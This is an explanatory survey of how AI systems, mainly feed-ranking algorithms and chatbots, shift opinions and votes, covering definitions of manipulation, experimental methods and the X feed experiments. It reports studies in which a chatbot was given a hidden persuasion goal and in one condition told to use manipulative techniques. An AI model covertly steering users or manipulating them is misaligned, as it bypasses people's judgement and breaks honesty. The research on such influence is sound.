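# Machine-to-human influence: how AI systems affect opinions, purchases and political choices

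## What machine-to-human influence is and why it is studied on its own

Machine-to-human influence is a change in a person's beliefs, preferences or actions caused by the output of an AI system. These systems include the software that orders posts on a social network and chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their effects range from a slightly more favorable view of a tax to a purchase or a vote.

A voter who is unsure whether her city should cap rents might read a newspaper editorial against the cap. An editor approved it, every subscriber gets the same words, and nobody answers the objections she thinks of as she reads. She might then scroll through a social media feed. Other people wrote the posts, but a ranking algorithm (software that chooses and orders the posts, results or products a person sees) has put three posts by angry landlords above one by a tenant she follows, because people like her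 tend to click on posts like those. Finally, she might ask a chatbot whether rent caps work. The chatbot writes an answer to her question, and when she replies that her own rent has doubled, its next answer addresses that. All three may shift her opinion by the same amount, but only the feed and the chatbot use a machine to choose or write what she reads.

*Understanding Human-Machine Networks* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2015) sets aside telephone, e-mail and television networks because the medium there is more or less a "non-interfering intermediary". It focuses on networks whose machines transform what passes through, so that what comes out differs from what people put in. This criterion marks the edge of the subject fairly well. A printing press does not meet it. A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts newest first, barely meets it. Facebook's customised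 feed easily meets it, especially when the company sets it to maximise engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies, viewing time and other recorded reactions.

Machine-to-human influence includes machines that distribute human messages and machines that write their own, which differ greatly. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024), a series of philosophy posts, treats both as AI-mediated influence. To illustrate distribution, it describes a malicious man with thousands of followers. However well he knows how to attract their attention, the reach of his posts depends on the platform's recommender system, a ranking algorithm that picks items for each user. Generative AI removes the labour of writing the posts.

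### Where the category comes from

Researchers knew long before computers could hold a conversation that people respond to them socially. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) recounts how Clifford Nass and colleagues found in the 1990s that users applied norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers, and judged their personalities, even though they knew they were dealing with machines. This finding is known as "computers are social actors". Later experiments, reviewed in *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), extended it by showing that people return a computer's favours, apply gender and racial stereotypes to it, and feel distress when they watch someone mistreat a robot.

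However, according to the same review, people feel less gratitude, anger and pride toward machines than toward other people, cooperate with them less and exploit them more. They still conform to robots' judgements, and they tend to trust an algorithm's advice over another person's, unless they do not understand the advice or feel that it threatens their control over the decision.

In a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, described by Yasseri and colleagues, participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each participant played with either a human or a bot, and the experimenters either told them the truth about which it was or lied. Bots were better than humans at getting participants to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants were told that their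 partner was a bot. The same behaviour can therefore have a different effect depending on who people think is behind it, which is one reason not to assume that findings about human persuaders also apply to machines.

The category owes much to Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019). Their paper *Machine behaviour* proposed that scientists study AI systems somewhat as biologists study animals, by observing what they do in their surroundings. Companies often keep their code secret, and even a researcher who has the code may be unable to predict the output, especially when the algorithm is changing the environment in which it runs. *Machine behaviour* split the study of mixed human-machine systems into three topics: machines shaping human behaviour, humans shaping machine behaviour, and "co-behaviour", in which both happen together. Under the first, it listed questions that remain central, such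 as whether news-filtering algorithms alter the distribution of public opinion and how much bots have affected elections.

They also warned that the split is partly for convenience. A product recommender continually learns from customers' choices, and its recommendations in turn affect those choices. If a shopper sees a lot of running shoes and buys a lot of them, it is hard to tell which came first. This is much of the reason machine influence is difficult to measure.

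Tsvetkova and colleagues responded to this entanglement by treating humans and machines as a single social system, made up of many people and many independent machines. Outcomes in such a system differ from purely human ones for three reasons. Machines act differently from people, and people act differently toward machines than toward each other. Suspecting that machines are present, or having dealt with them, can also change how people treat other people. If that is right, adding up the effects of separate one-to-one conversations will not give the effect on a society.

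Their framework excludes recommender systems, which they class as background infrastructure. Yasseri and colleagues include them, defining an artificial agent as any system whose outputs or actions elicit human responses. They call the study of how these interactions affect individuals, organisations and societies the "behavioural sociology of humans and machines". This broader definition suits the study of opinion better, because a feed can change what someone believes without addressing them directly.

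Yasseri and colleagues also suggest how familiar social processes might change when one party is a machine. With categorisation, the designer's choice of name, voice and job title also determines which stereotypes users will apply to the system. Reciprocity can become lopsided, because people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling little duty to cooperate back. A machine's output can gain authority because an organisation's rules give it weight, even though the system has no human understanding of the role. The researchers present these ideas as questions to investigate, and they separate what a machine observably does from the intentions people read into it.

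The newest of the frameworks, *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), grew out of a 2025 workshop and has a wider scope. It covers how to assess the behaviour of AI systems, how to use AI to study people, and how people and AI interact. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include clocks. It describes interactions by the system's role (for instance recommender, tutor, manager or companion), how designers have arranged the exchange, and who has the right to decide. These features affect people through trust, motivation, learning and their sense of control. The arrangement can matter even when the role stays the same. In one study it cites, people who wrote with a language model felt less autonomous and less capable when the model produced the first draft than when they drafted first and asked for revisions.

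### What sets a machine apart from other influences

Arguments for studying machines separately rest on a few features, which systems have to very different degrees. One is that chatbots reply to the user. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, thought this gave generative AI a new risk profile, because a system can adjust its approach to each thing the user writes. Over many exchanges, it can also influence someone in steps too small to notice. Nobody reviews the great majority of these conversations, whereas an editorial has at least been read by an editor.

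Feeds adapt to each person by choosing which posts to show, and chatbots by changing what they write. Cardiff University's series raises concerns about digital influence in general, but describes the effect of personalised targeting as contested so far and "if anything, small", so this adaptation may not make feeds and chatbots far more powerful.

AI systems also differ in how quickly they learn from people's reactions. Companies that run advertising and social media can re-estimate their matching models cheaply and often, so what users clicked on recently can soon affect what they see. A chatbot adapts within a conversation, but the most advanced language models cost so much to train that developers update them only at long intervals.

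Rahwan and colleagues note that a single software update can change how millions of driverless cars behave. A change in a chatbot's tone could spread the same way. A newspaper chain would find it harder to change how all its columnists write overnight.

A machine may produce something no human author chose. The usual example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game whose decisive 37th move went against centuries of accepted strategy. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reports AlphaGo's own estimate that a human would have played the move with a probability of one in 10,000. The program had arrived at the move by playing against itself rather than by imitating people. Human players then studied its games and developed many new strategies. This is an unusually clear case of machine-to-human influence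 because no human originated the idea. It is very different from political influence, though, because Go has a winner, so players could see that the move worked.

Most of these features existed separately before AI. A canvasser replies and adapts, a shopkeeper learns what sells, and a television network reaches millions. But no canvasser or network could hold a separate, adapting exchange with each of several million people at the same time. Only experiments can show whether this combination makes the influence stronger.

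### The objection that a machine is only a medium

The owner of a feed chooses what it should maximise, and people wrote nearly everything a chatbot learned from. One could therefore argue that the influence is theirs and that the machine only passes it on.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) develop this idea most fully in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as technologies that let people use information other people have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's outputs during training. Two of the four, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, argue further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that a language model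 creates social relations between its users and the people who wrote its training texts, and that the feeling of interacting with just a machine is an illusion.

The objection is hard to fault as a claim about responsibility, and Rahwan and colleagues accept it. If a dog bites a passer-by, the owner is responsible, but anyone who wants fewer bites still has to know how dogs behave. Likewise, the owner's intentions do not fully determine how a machine will affect people. A system built to nudge children into better study habits could also end up nudging them toward certain branded products. Cardiff University's series describes one version of this problem, which it calls "unwitting manipulation". A person with no bad intentions uses generative AI to produce a message, but the ways the AI tends to influence people do not match the standards people set for good influence.

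The objection is also compatible with large effects. Farrell and colleagues say that seeing models as cultural technologies implies a greater potential impact, and point out that advances in printing played an important role in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. Someone who accepts their account can still ask how far a given chatbot moves opinion about rent caps.

Part of the comparison is also out of date. In March 2025 they could write that language models were no more like intelligent agents than library card catalogues were. By November 2026 *AI Behavioral Science* was describing swarms of AI agents that, unlike card catalogues, coordinate in ways nobody had anticipated.

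### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Influence can be fair or unfair, and most people would want to know which kind a machine had used to change their mind. Persuasion ordinarily means changing someone's mind or actions by communicating with them, for example by giving reasons they can examine and reject. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

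El-Sayed and colleagues divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion, and count it as persuasion only if the target can, at least in theory, resist it. They then divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Both kinds of AI output are likely to convince users to "shape, reinforce, or change their behaviours, beliefs, or preferences". Rationally persuasive output does so with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to reduce the person's control over a decision or the quality of that decision. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation, but playing on someone's guilt can also be manipulative even if every statement is true.

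The scheme also separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation wrongs a person by bypassing her reasoning, even if the result benefits her. Rational persuasion does not wrong her in this way, but its outcome can still be terrible. For example, someone might follow good general advice and cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

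Real conversations rarely involve only rational persuasion or only manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence about exercise but also shames the client about his body. Personalisation can serve either purpose. A speaker can use the same kind of personal knowledge to offer someone with a history of burnout good reasons to take a break, or to single out an anxious person and manipulate him through fear.

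A standard philosophical definition says that manipulation is intentional and covert influence. Applying it to machines raises a further problem, because it is unclear what it would mean for a chatbot to intend anything. The definition of manipulative output avoids this problem because it depends only on what the output is likely to do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same scheme but restores the word "deliberately". However, its measurements count manipulative cues in the text, which doesn't require knowing what the model intended.

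Ranking does not fit this scheme well. Moving a post up a feed gives the reader no reasons, so it is not rational persuasion, and it need not deceive anyone. It most resembles nudging, which Akbulut and colleagues define as changing how a person's choices are arranged and distinguish from manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues, however, list default options and cherry-picking among the mechanisms that can contribute to harmful persuasion. "Influence" is the safer word for what feeds do because it implies no judgement about the means.

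Some evidence suggests that an AI system's use of manipulative techniques is not a reliable guide to its effect on people. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Some participants read one-sided information cards. Others spent at least five turns talking with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one view. In one condition the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they gave it the goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive. The model did change beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so counting those cues cannot replace measuring the effect on participants.

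## How researchers separate a machine's influence from ordinary media effects

People who watch Fox News vote Republican more often than people who don't, but that alone is weak evidence that the channel changes votes, because Republicans are more likely to watch it. Systems that choose content for people make the problem worse. If a ranking algorithm has learned that someone likes posts by angry landlords, it will show her more of them, so her feed will match her opinions whether or not it has affected them.

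In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) used internal data from Meta, which owns both platforms, to study political ads before the 2020 US presidential election. On Facebook, Democrats mainly saw Democratic presidential ads and Republicans mainly saw Republican ones, while undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. Comparing the ads people saw with the votes they cast would therefore probably show a strong link. But the researchers also ran an experiment, removing all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the election. After adjusting for the number of outcomes tested, they detected no effect on turnout, vote choice, feelings about Donald Trump or any of their other main measures.

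Random assignment works because chance, rather than people's own tastes, decides who receives the message, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including opinions that nobody measured. Where researchers can't run an experiment, they look for a case in which something close to chance decided who received the message. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a review of the evidence, describes how Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan did this for Fox News. Between 1996 and 2000, some American towns got the channel on their cable systems and others didn't, for reasons that had little to do with their politics. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared whole towns, instead of viewers with non-viewers, and found that the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote was about half a percentage point higher where cable carried Fox News.

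### What each comparison isolates

An experiment measures a difference between groups, so the meaning of its result depends on what the control group received. In many chatbot experiments, the control group gets no persuasive message but usually still talks to a chatbot about something harmless. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. This placebo keeps the typing and novelty roughly equal between groups, so the main difference is the persuasion.

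Comparing a persuasive chatbot with a placebo shows how much the chatbot influenced people, but not whether any of that influence came from its being a machine. If a conversation with the chatbot moves people ten points toward supporting a rent cap, a good pamphlet might have moved them nine.

Researchers measure what conversation adds by comparing it with a static message, a fixed text that the reader cannot answer. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, some British participants read a 200-word persuasive message by an AI model and others had a conversation with the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o (a difference of 2.9 points on a 0–100 scale of agreement) and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5 (3.6 points). These figures imply that the static messages moved people by about 7 points, so roughly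 two-thirds of the effect didn't need a conversation. The remaining third may not come only from the back-and-forth, because the persuasive conversations in these experiments lasted nine minutes on average and almost certainly gave people far more to read than 200 words. A static text as long as a typical conversation would make a cleaner comparison. Since both formats used AI, the result also doesn't show how persuasive a human writer would have been.

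Separating a machine's influence from ordinary media effects requires a comparison with human persuaders, and the result depends on which humans are chosen. In the 2026 experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. AI beat randomly chosen online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. In a separate study, it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Earlier studies recruited only online workers. Doing the same in the 2026 experiments would have made AI's lead over humans look nearly twice as large as its lead over the debaters.

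Knowing that an AI persuaded better than people also doesn't explain why. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. So Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of the AI restricted to roughly the debaters' message length and response time. By then the debaters had also spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. The unrestricted AI still beat them by 4.1 points, but the restricted one did no better than they did. This suggests that the AI's advantage came from how much it could write in the time available. But the test restricted length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects.

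In another design, everyone reads the same text, but researchers tell some readers that a person wrote it and others that an AI system did. Any difference in how the groups respond must come from what they believe about the source. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, labelling messages as AI-generated has not so far made them less persuasive. If that holds, a machine's influence depends mostly on what it writes. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, by contrast, bots lost their advantage once participants knew they were bots. The reason may be that players have to guess what their partner will do next, while readers can judge an argument without trusting its author.

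Feeds need a different comparison because the machine doesn't write the posts. Researchers assign some users to an algorithmic feed and others to a chronological one, as one experiment on X (formerly Twitter) did. People wrote the posts in both, so the comparison isolates what the algorithm does with them. An algorithmic feed can reorder posts from accounts the user follows, add posts from strangers and keep the user scrolling for longer, and the comparison measures these effects together. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, since it favours accounts that post often. The comparison therefore measures the effect of switching from one way of choosing posts to another. It doesn't show how either feed compares with reading a newspaper.

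### Measuring the size of an effect

Studies report their results in different units, which makes them easy to misread. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise in support from 40% to 42% is 2 percentage points. Many chatbot studies, including the two above, instead use the term for a one-point change in the average answer on a 0–100 scale. If that average rises by ten points, everyone may have warmed to the policy a little, or a few people may have changed their minds completely, so the rise doesn't mean that 10% of people switched sides. Election results depend on how many people switch sides, so the two kinds of percentage point are not interchangeable.

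Other studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers normally vary. If the standard deviation on a 0–100 scale is 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD. This makes results on different scales comparable, but the numbers are hard to picture. For comparison, college graduates in Allcott and colleagues' control groups scored 0.67 SD higher on political knowledge than non-graduates. Affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other, has by one estimate grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. Allcott and colleagues could rule out advertising effects larger than 0.043 SD on either measure, which for polarization is about two years' growth.

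Researchers also have to decide whose answers to count. The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between everyone assigned to a treatment and everyone assigned to the control, whether or not they were exposed to it. In an advertising experiment on Yahoo that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, only 64% of the treatment group saw the ads. The intention-to-treat calculation includes the other 36% because the people who saw the ads had visited particular websites, and comparing only them with the whole control group would reintroduce the selection bias that random assignment had removed.

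The intention-to-treat effect is useful in practice because it measures what happens on average when a company switches something on. But it can make a strong message look weak if few people saw it. In a test of a covertly persuasive chatbot by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 40% of the people assigned to the chatbot never saw the argument.

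To compare messages that reached different numbers of people, DellaVigna and Gentzkow use the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Kaplan had introduced in 2007. It estimates how many people changed their behaviour, as a percentage of those who received the message and were not already persuaded:

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here f is the persuasion rate in percent, and yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that take the action being studied, such as voting for a ballot measure. Similarly, eT and eC are the shares of each group that received the message, and y0 is the share of people who would have taken the action with no message. When researchers can't observe y0, they use yC instead.

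Suppose, using invented numbers, that 42% of the treatment group and 40% of the control group support a measure. Half the treatment group saw the message, nobody in the control group did, and 40% would have supported the measure anyway. Dividing the difference in support, 0.02, by the difference in exposure, 0.5, gives 0.04. Dividing that by the 0.6 who were not already supporters gives 0.067, or 6.7%. In a treatment group of 1,000 people, 500 saw the message and 300 of those were not already supporters. The message produced 20 extra supporters, which is 6.7% of those 300.

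The adjustment can be large. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing that encourages people to vote raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the treatment group received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. The same calculation brings some very different findings about partisan media closer together. Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 points, a persuasion rate of 11.6%; the Russian television station NTV raised opposition voting by 2.2 points in 1999, a rate of 10.2%; and subscriptions to the *Washington Post* raised reported Democratic voting by 11.2 points in a 2005 experiment, a rate of 20.0%.

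However, Jun and Lee (2022), in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*, showed that this formula often overstates persuasion. The measured effect comes from people who saw the message only because it became available, such as those who would watch Fox News if their cable system carried it. They are probably easier to persuade than Democrats who would never watch it, yet the formula treats them as typical of everyone. It can also produce a rate above 100%. Jun and Lee's more cautious figure is the persuasion rate multiplied by the difference in exposure. If the message never dissuades anyone, this is the lowest rate for the whole population that fits the data. In the invented example, it is 6.7% × 0.5, or 3.3%.

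### What media research found before chatbots

Early writers on propaganda thought mass media were very powerful. In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann described citizens as largely at the mercy of persuaders. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and colleagues later followed voters through US presidential campaigns, in two studies that DellaVigna and Gentzkow recount. After months of campaigning, most voters were more convinced of the views they had started with, and very few had changed party. The idea that mass communication had "minimal effects" dominated research for decades. But these voters had chosen their own media, so the studies could not settle how strong media effects were.

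Field experiments later gave much better evidence. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 earlier field experiments and added nine of their own, run with a door-to-door canvassing organisation. In the earlier experiments, campaign contact and advertising in the last two months before a general election changed votes by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess was that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts. Where they could, they estimated the effect on people the campaign had reached, so low exposure is unlikely to explain the result. Their own nine experiments found an average effect of zero.

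On ballot measures, however, contact moved votes by an average of 3.23 points. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most voters choose between candidates by party label, and ballot measures have no such label. Many chatbot experiments also ask about policies rather than candidates, so 3 points is a fairer benchmark for them than zero.

Campaign ads do little even when researchers make sure that people watch them. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched one or two of 49 campaign ads, or a placebo ad for car insurance. On average, an ad moved opinions of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The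 researchers found very little evidence of much larger effects for any kind of ad or voter.

The viewers were survey participants, like the people in the chatbot studies, so a captive audience cannot by itself explain why chatbots have such large effects in surveys. However, opinions of presidential candidates are probably harder to change than opinions of a policy.

Personal contact can be much more effective than print, at least at getting people to vote. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, door-to-door canvassing had a persuasion rate of 15.6%, compared with 1.0% for postal cards with the same content. It may therefore be better to compare a chatbot with a canvasser than with an advertisement.

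### What random assignment does not fix

A participant who has just argued with a chatbot for ten minutes can guess what the researchers hope to see, and may answer accordingly. Researchers call this a demand effect. Using a placebo conversation about a neutral topic as the comparison doesn't remove it, because that conversation doesn't suggest a particular answer. Comparing AI with human persuaders works better, since both groups have the same reason to give the expected answer. Researchers can also measure an action that takes more effort than answering a question. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) counted a petition as signed only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address.

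People also have less reason to keep up a polite answer for months. The researchers who compared AI with human persuaders surveyed their participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention or a wish to please can't easily explain effects that last this long. That seems right for the 1.9 points that lasted. The other 11 may have been real persuasion that wore off or partly politeness from the start, and researchers cannot tell which from a follow-up survey.

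The effects of ordinary campaigns fade. Kalla and Broockman found that contacting voters long before a general election often appeared to work when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect was gone when they measured again later. In the 2025 chatbot experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. AI's influence doesn't seem to fade faster than a human persuader's, but a chatbot effect measured within minutes is a poor comparison for an advertising effect measured on election day.

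Paying participants raises a separate problem. The conversations in the comparison with human persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes, on subjects the debaters had picked. In the 2025 experiments, people could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, yet on average they continued for seven, so money wasn't the only thing that kept them there. But it had brought them to the conversation. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that paid participants give a chatbot "a degree of captive attention" that people may not give it elsewhere. Such experiments measure the effect of a conversation once it happens, so researchers need separate evidence on whether and how often people encounter the message.

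Most experiments also assume that treating one participant doesn't affect another. If a woman tells a friend in the control group what the chatbot told her, the chatbot influences both groups and the measured difference between them shrinks. Rival campaigns rarely interfere with an experiment. Kalla and Broockman point out that an opposing campaign can't reply only to the treatment group unless it knows who is in it. The experiment can therefore cleanly estimate the effect of one extra contact while everything else stays the same. But if a campaign offered every voter a persuasive chatbot, its opponents could do the same, and the effects might cancel out.

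Studying whole areas partly solves this problem, because the measured effect then includes the influence of talk between neighbours. The Fox News study compared towns. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised experiment with political ads that people saw more than 1.1 million times, measured the Democratic vote share in each precinct, and found that the effect was still small.

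## Ranking: how feeds and search results affect opinions

A ranking algorithm can change opinions only by changing which posts or search results people see, and in what order. Companies usually set it to predict what each person will react to, so any political effect may be unintended.

### How a ranking algorithm orders a feed

X has published an unusually full description of its ranking system. According to the documentation X (2026) released with its code in May, the software first gathers candidate posts when a user opens the "For You" feed. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others are from accounts the user doesn't follow. To find the second group, one neural network turns the user's past activity into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the software picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It then removes duplicates, old posts,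 posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

A larger model, built on the same design as the chatbot Grok, then estimates how likely this user is to react to each remaining post in each of 15 ways. These include liking it, replying, reposting, pausing over it, following its author, blocking its author and reporting it. Each kind of reaction has a weight, and the post's score is the weighted sum:

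score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + … + w(report) × P(report)

P(like) is the predicted probability of a like, w(like) is the weight the company gives to likes, and so on. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The software lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise fill the feed, adjusts the scores of strangers' posts, and puts the highest-scoring posts first.

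In the rent-cap example, suppose the voter has a 10% chance of liking the tenant's post and a 1% chance of replying to it. The angry landlord's post annoys her, so she has only a 4% chance of liking it but a 5% chance of replying. With invented weights, the scores come out like this:

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 1 | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
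| Tenant | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Landlord | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Raising one weight puts the landlord first, even though the posts and her tastes haven't changed. The order flips once a reply counts for more than 1.5 times as much as a like. A negative weight can flip it back. If she also has a 1% chance of blocking the landlord, and a block counts −20, his score falls from 0.29 to 0.09.

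Whoever sets the weights therefore has a lot of control over the feed, and outsiders rarely know the values. Twitter (now X) published its weights in 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called this a first for a major platform, but noted that the company kept the weights separate from the code because it needed to adjust them so often. The documentation of a later release left the values out, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The list of reactions has changed too. The 2026 list includes pausing over a post, which the 2023 formula didn't seem to count. Narayanan had welcomed that omission because counting pauses would reward junk that people stare at but would never share.

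X also says it has removed all the hand-written features, and most of the rules of thumb, that earlier versions used to judge relevance. If so, the feed could favor one political side because posts from that side get more reactions, even if none of the code is about politics.

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking formula to favor conversations between people over posts from publishers' pages. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), a study of what users' feeds contained over several years, estimates that this had a very large, immediate and lasting effect on the share of political posts in people's feeds. The number of political posts barely changed, so the share must have shifted mostly because the number of other posts changed.

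### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence that changing a feed can sometimes change people's opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed. Working without X's cooperation, the researchers recruited active users in the United States, randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 users, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The main results are intention-to-treat effects, which compare users by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it.

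When the study began, 76% of the participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. Random assignment thus created two experiments. Among people who started on the chronological feed, it switched the algorithm on for some and left it off for the rest. Among those who started on the algorithmic feed, it switched the algorithm off for some. The effects, in standard deviations, were very different:

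| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

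Every effect of switching the algorithm on was statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off were significant. The 95% confidence interval for the combined attitudes runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be a third as large as the estimate or nearly twice as large. About 25% of the people who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. In the first group, 41% had an unfavorable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% in the second.

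Participants knew which feed they were using, but they seem unlikely to have guessed that the researchers would find a shift to the right. If they had, the people who switched the algorithm off should have moved to the left, and they didn't. That half of the experiment was large enough to show an effect, with 3,759 people, about three times as many as the other half.

Even so, nobody seems to have changed party. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that seven weeks is too short to change something as settled as party loyalty. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, though the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably. If that's right, the algorithm mostly moved people further in a direction they were already open to.

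To see what the algorithm had changed, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed also showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations, 27% more from political activists, 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli and colleagues, 2023), an earlier audit, had found a similar fall in news. Reuters and the *New York Times* lost most from Twitter's engagement ranking, while Elon Musk's account gained most.

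It isn't clear why conservative posts did better. Musk had bought the company the previous autumn, and Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. But they also cite a study that found Twitter's algorithm favoring right-wing content years before he bought it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist whose comments appear in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted the most engaging political posts, which happened to be conservative. A similar algorithm might favor liberal posts on another platform or in another country.

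### Why switching off might not undo the effect

The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) describes the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off as "very surprising at first". The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. An algorithmic feed shows a user posts from activists she has never heard of, and she follows a few of them. If she later goes back to a chronological feed, it will still include those activists' posts.

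The data on followed accounts fit this. Among users who started on the chronological feed, about 12% of those moved to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many followed liberal accounts or news outlets. The researchers also checked what the moved users would see if they returned to the chronological feed, and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts than in the feeds of users who had stayed on it. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

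This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't prove that the newly followed accounts changed anyone's opinions. The figures on following come from only 556 of the users who started on the chronological feed, and some people may have followed conservatives because their views were already moving right. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by switching the algorithm on for some weeks, switching it off again, and checking whether the opinions last.

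Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently from other users. The positive result rests entirely on 1,206 such people, 580 of whom switched. They were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. In a survey reported in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans said they preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users leaned the other way. Fewer people change the default setting, as these participants had, than say they would like to. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and other characteristics, and the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained. But they acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a wish for control.

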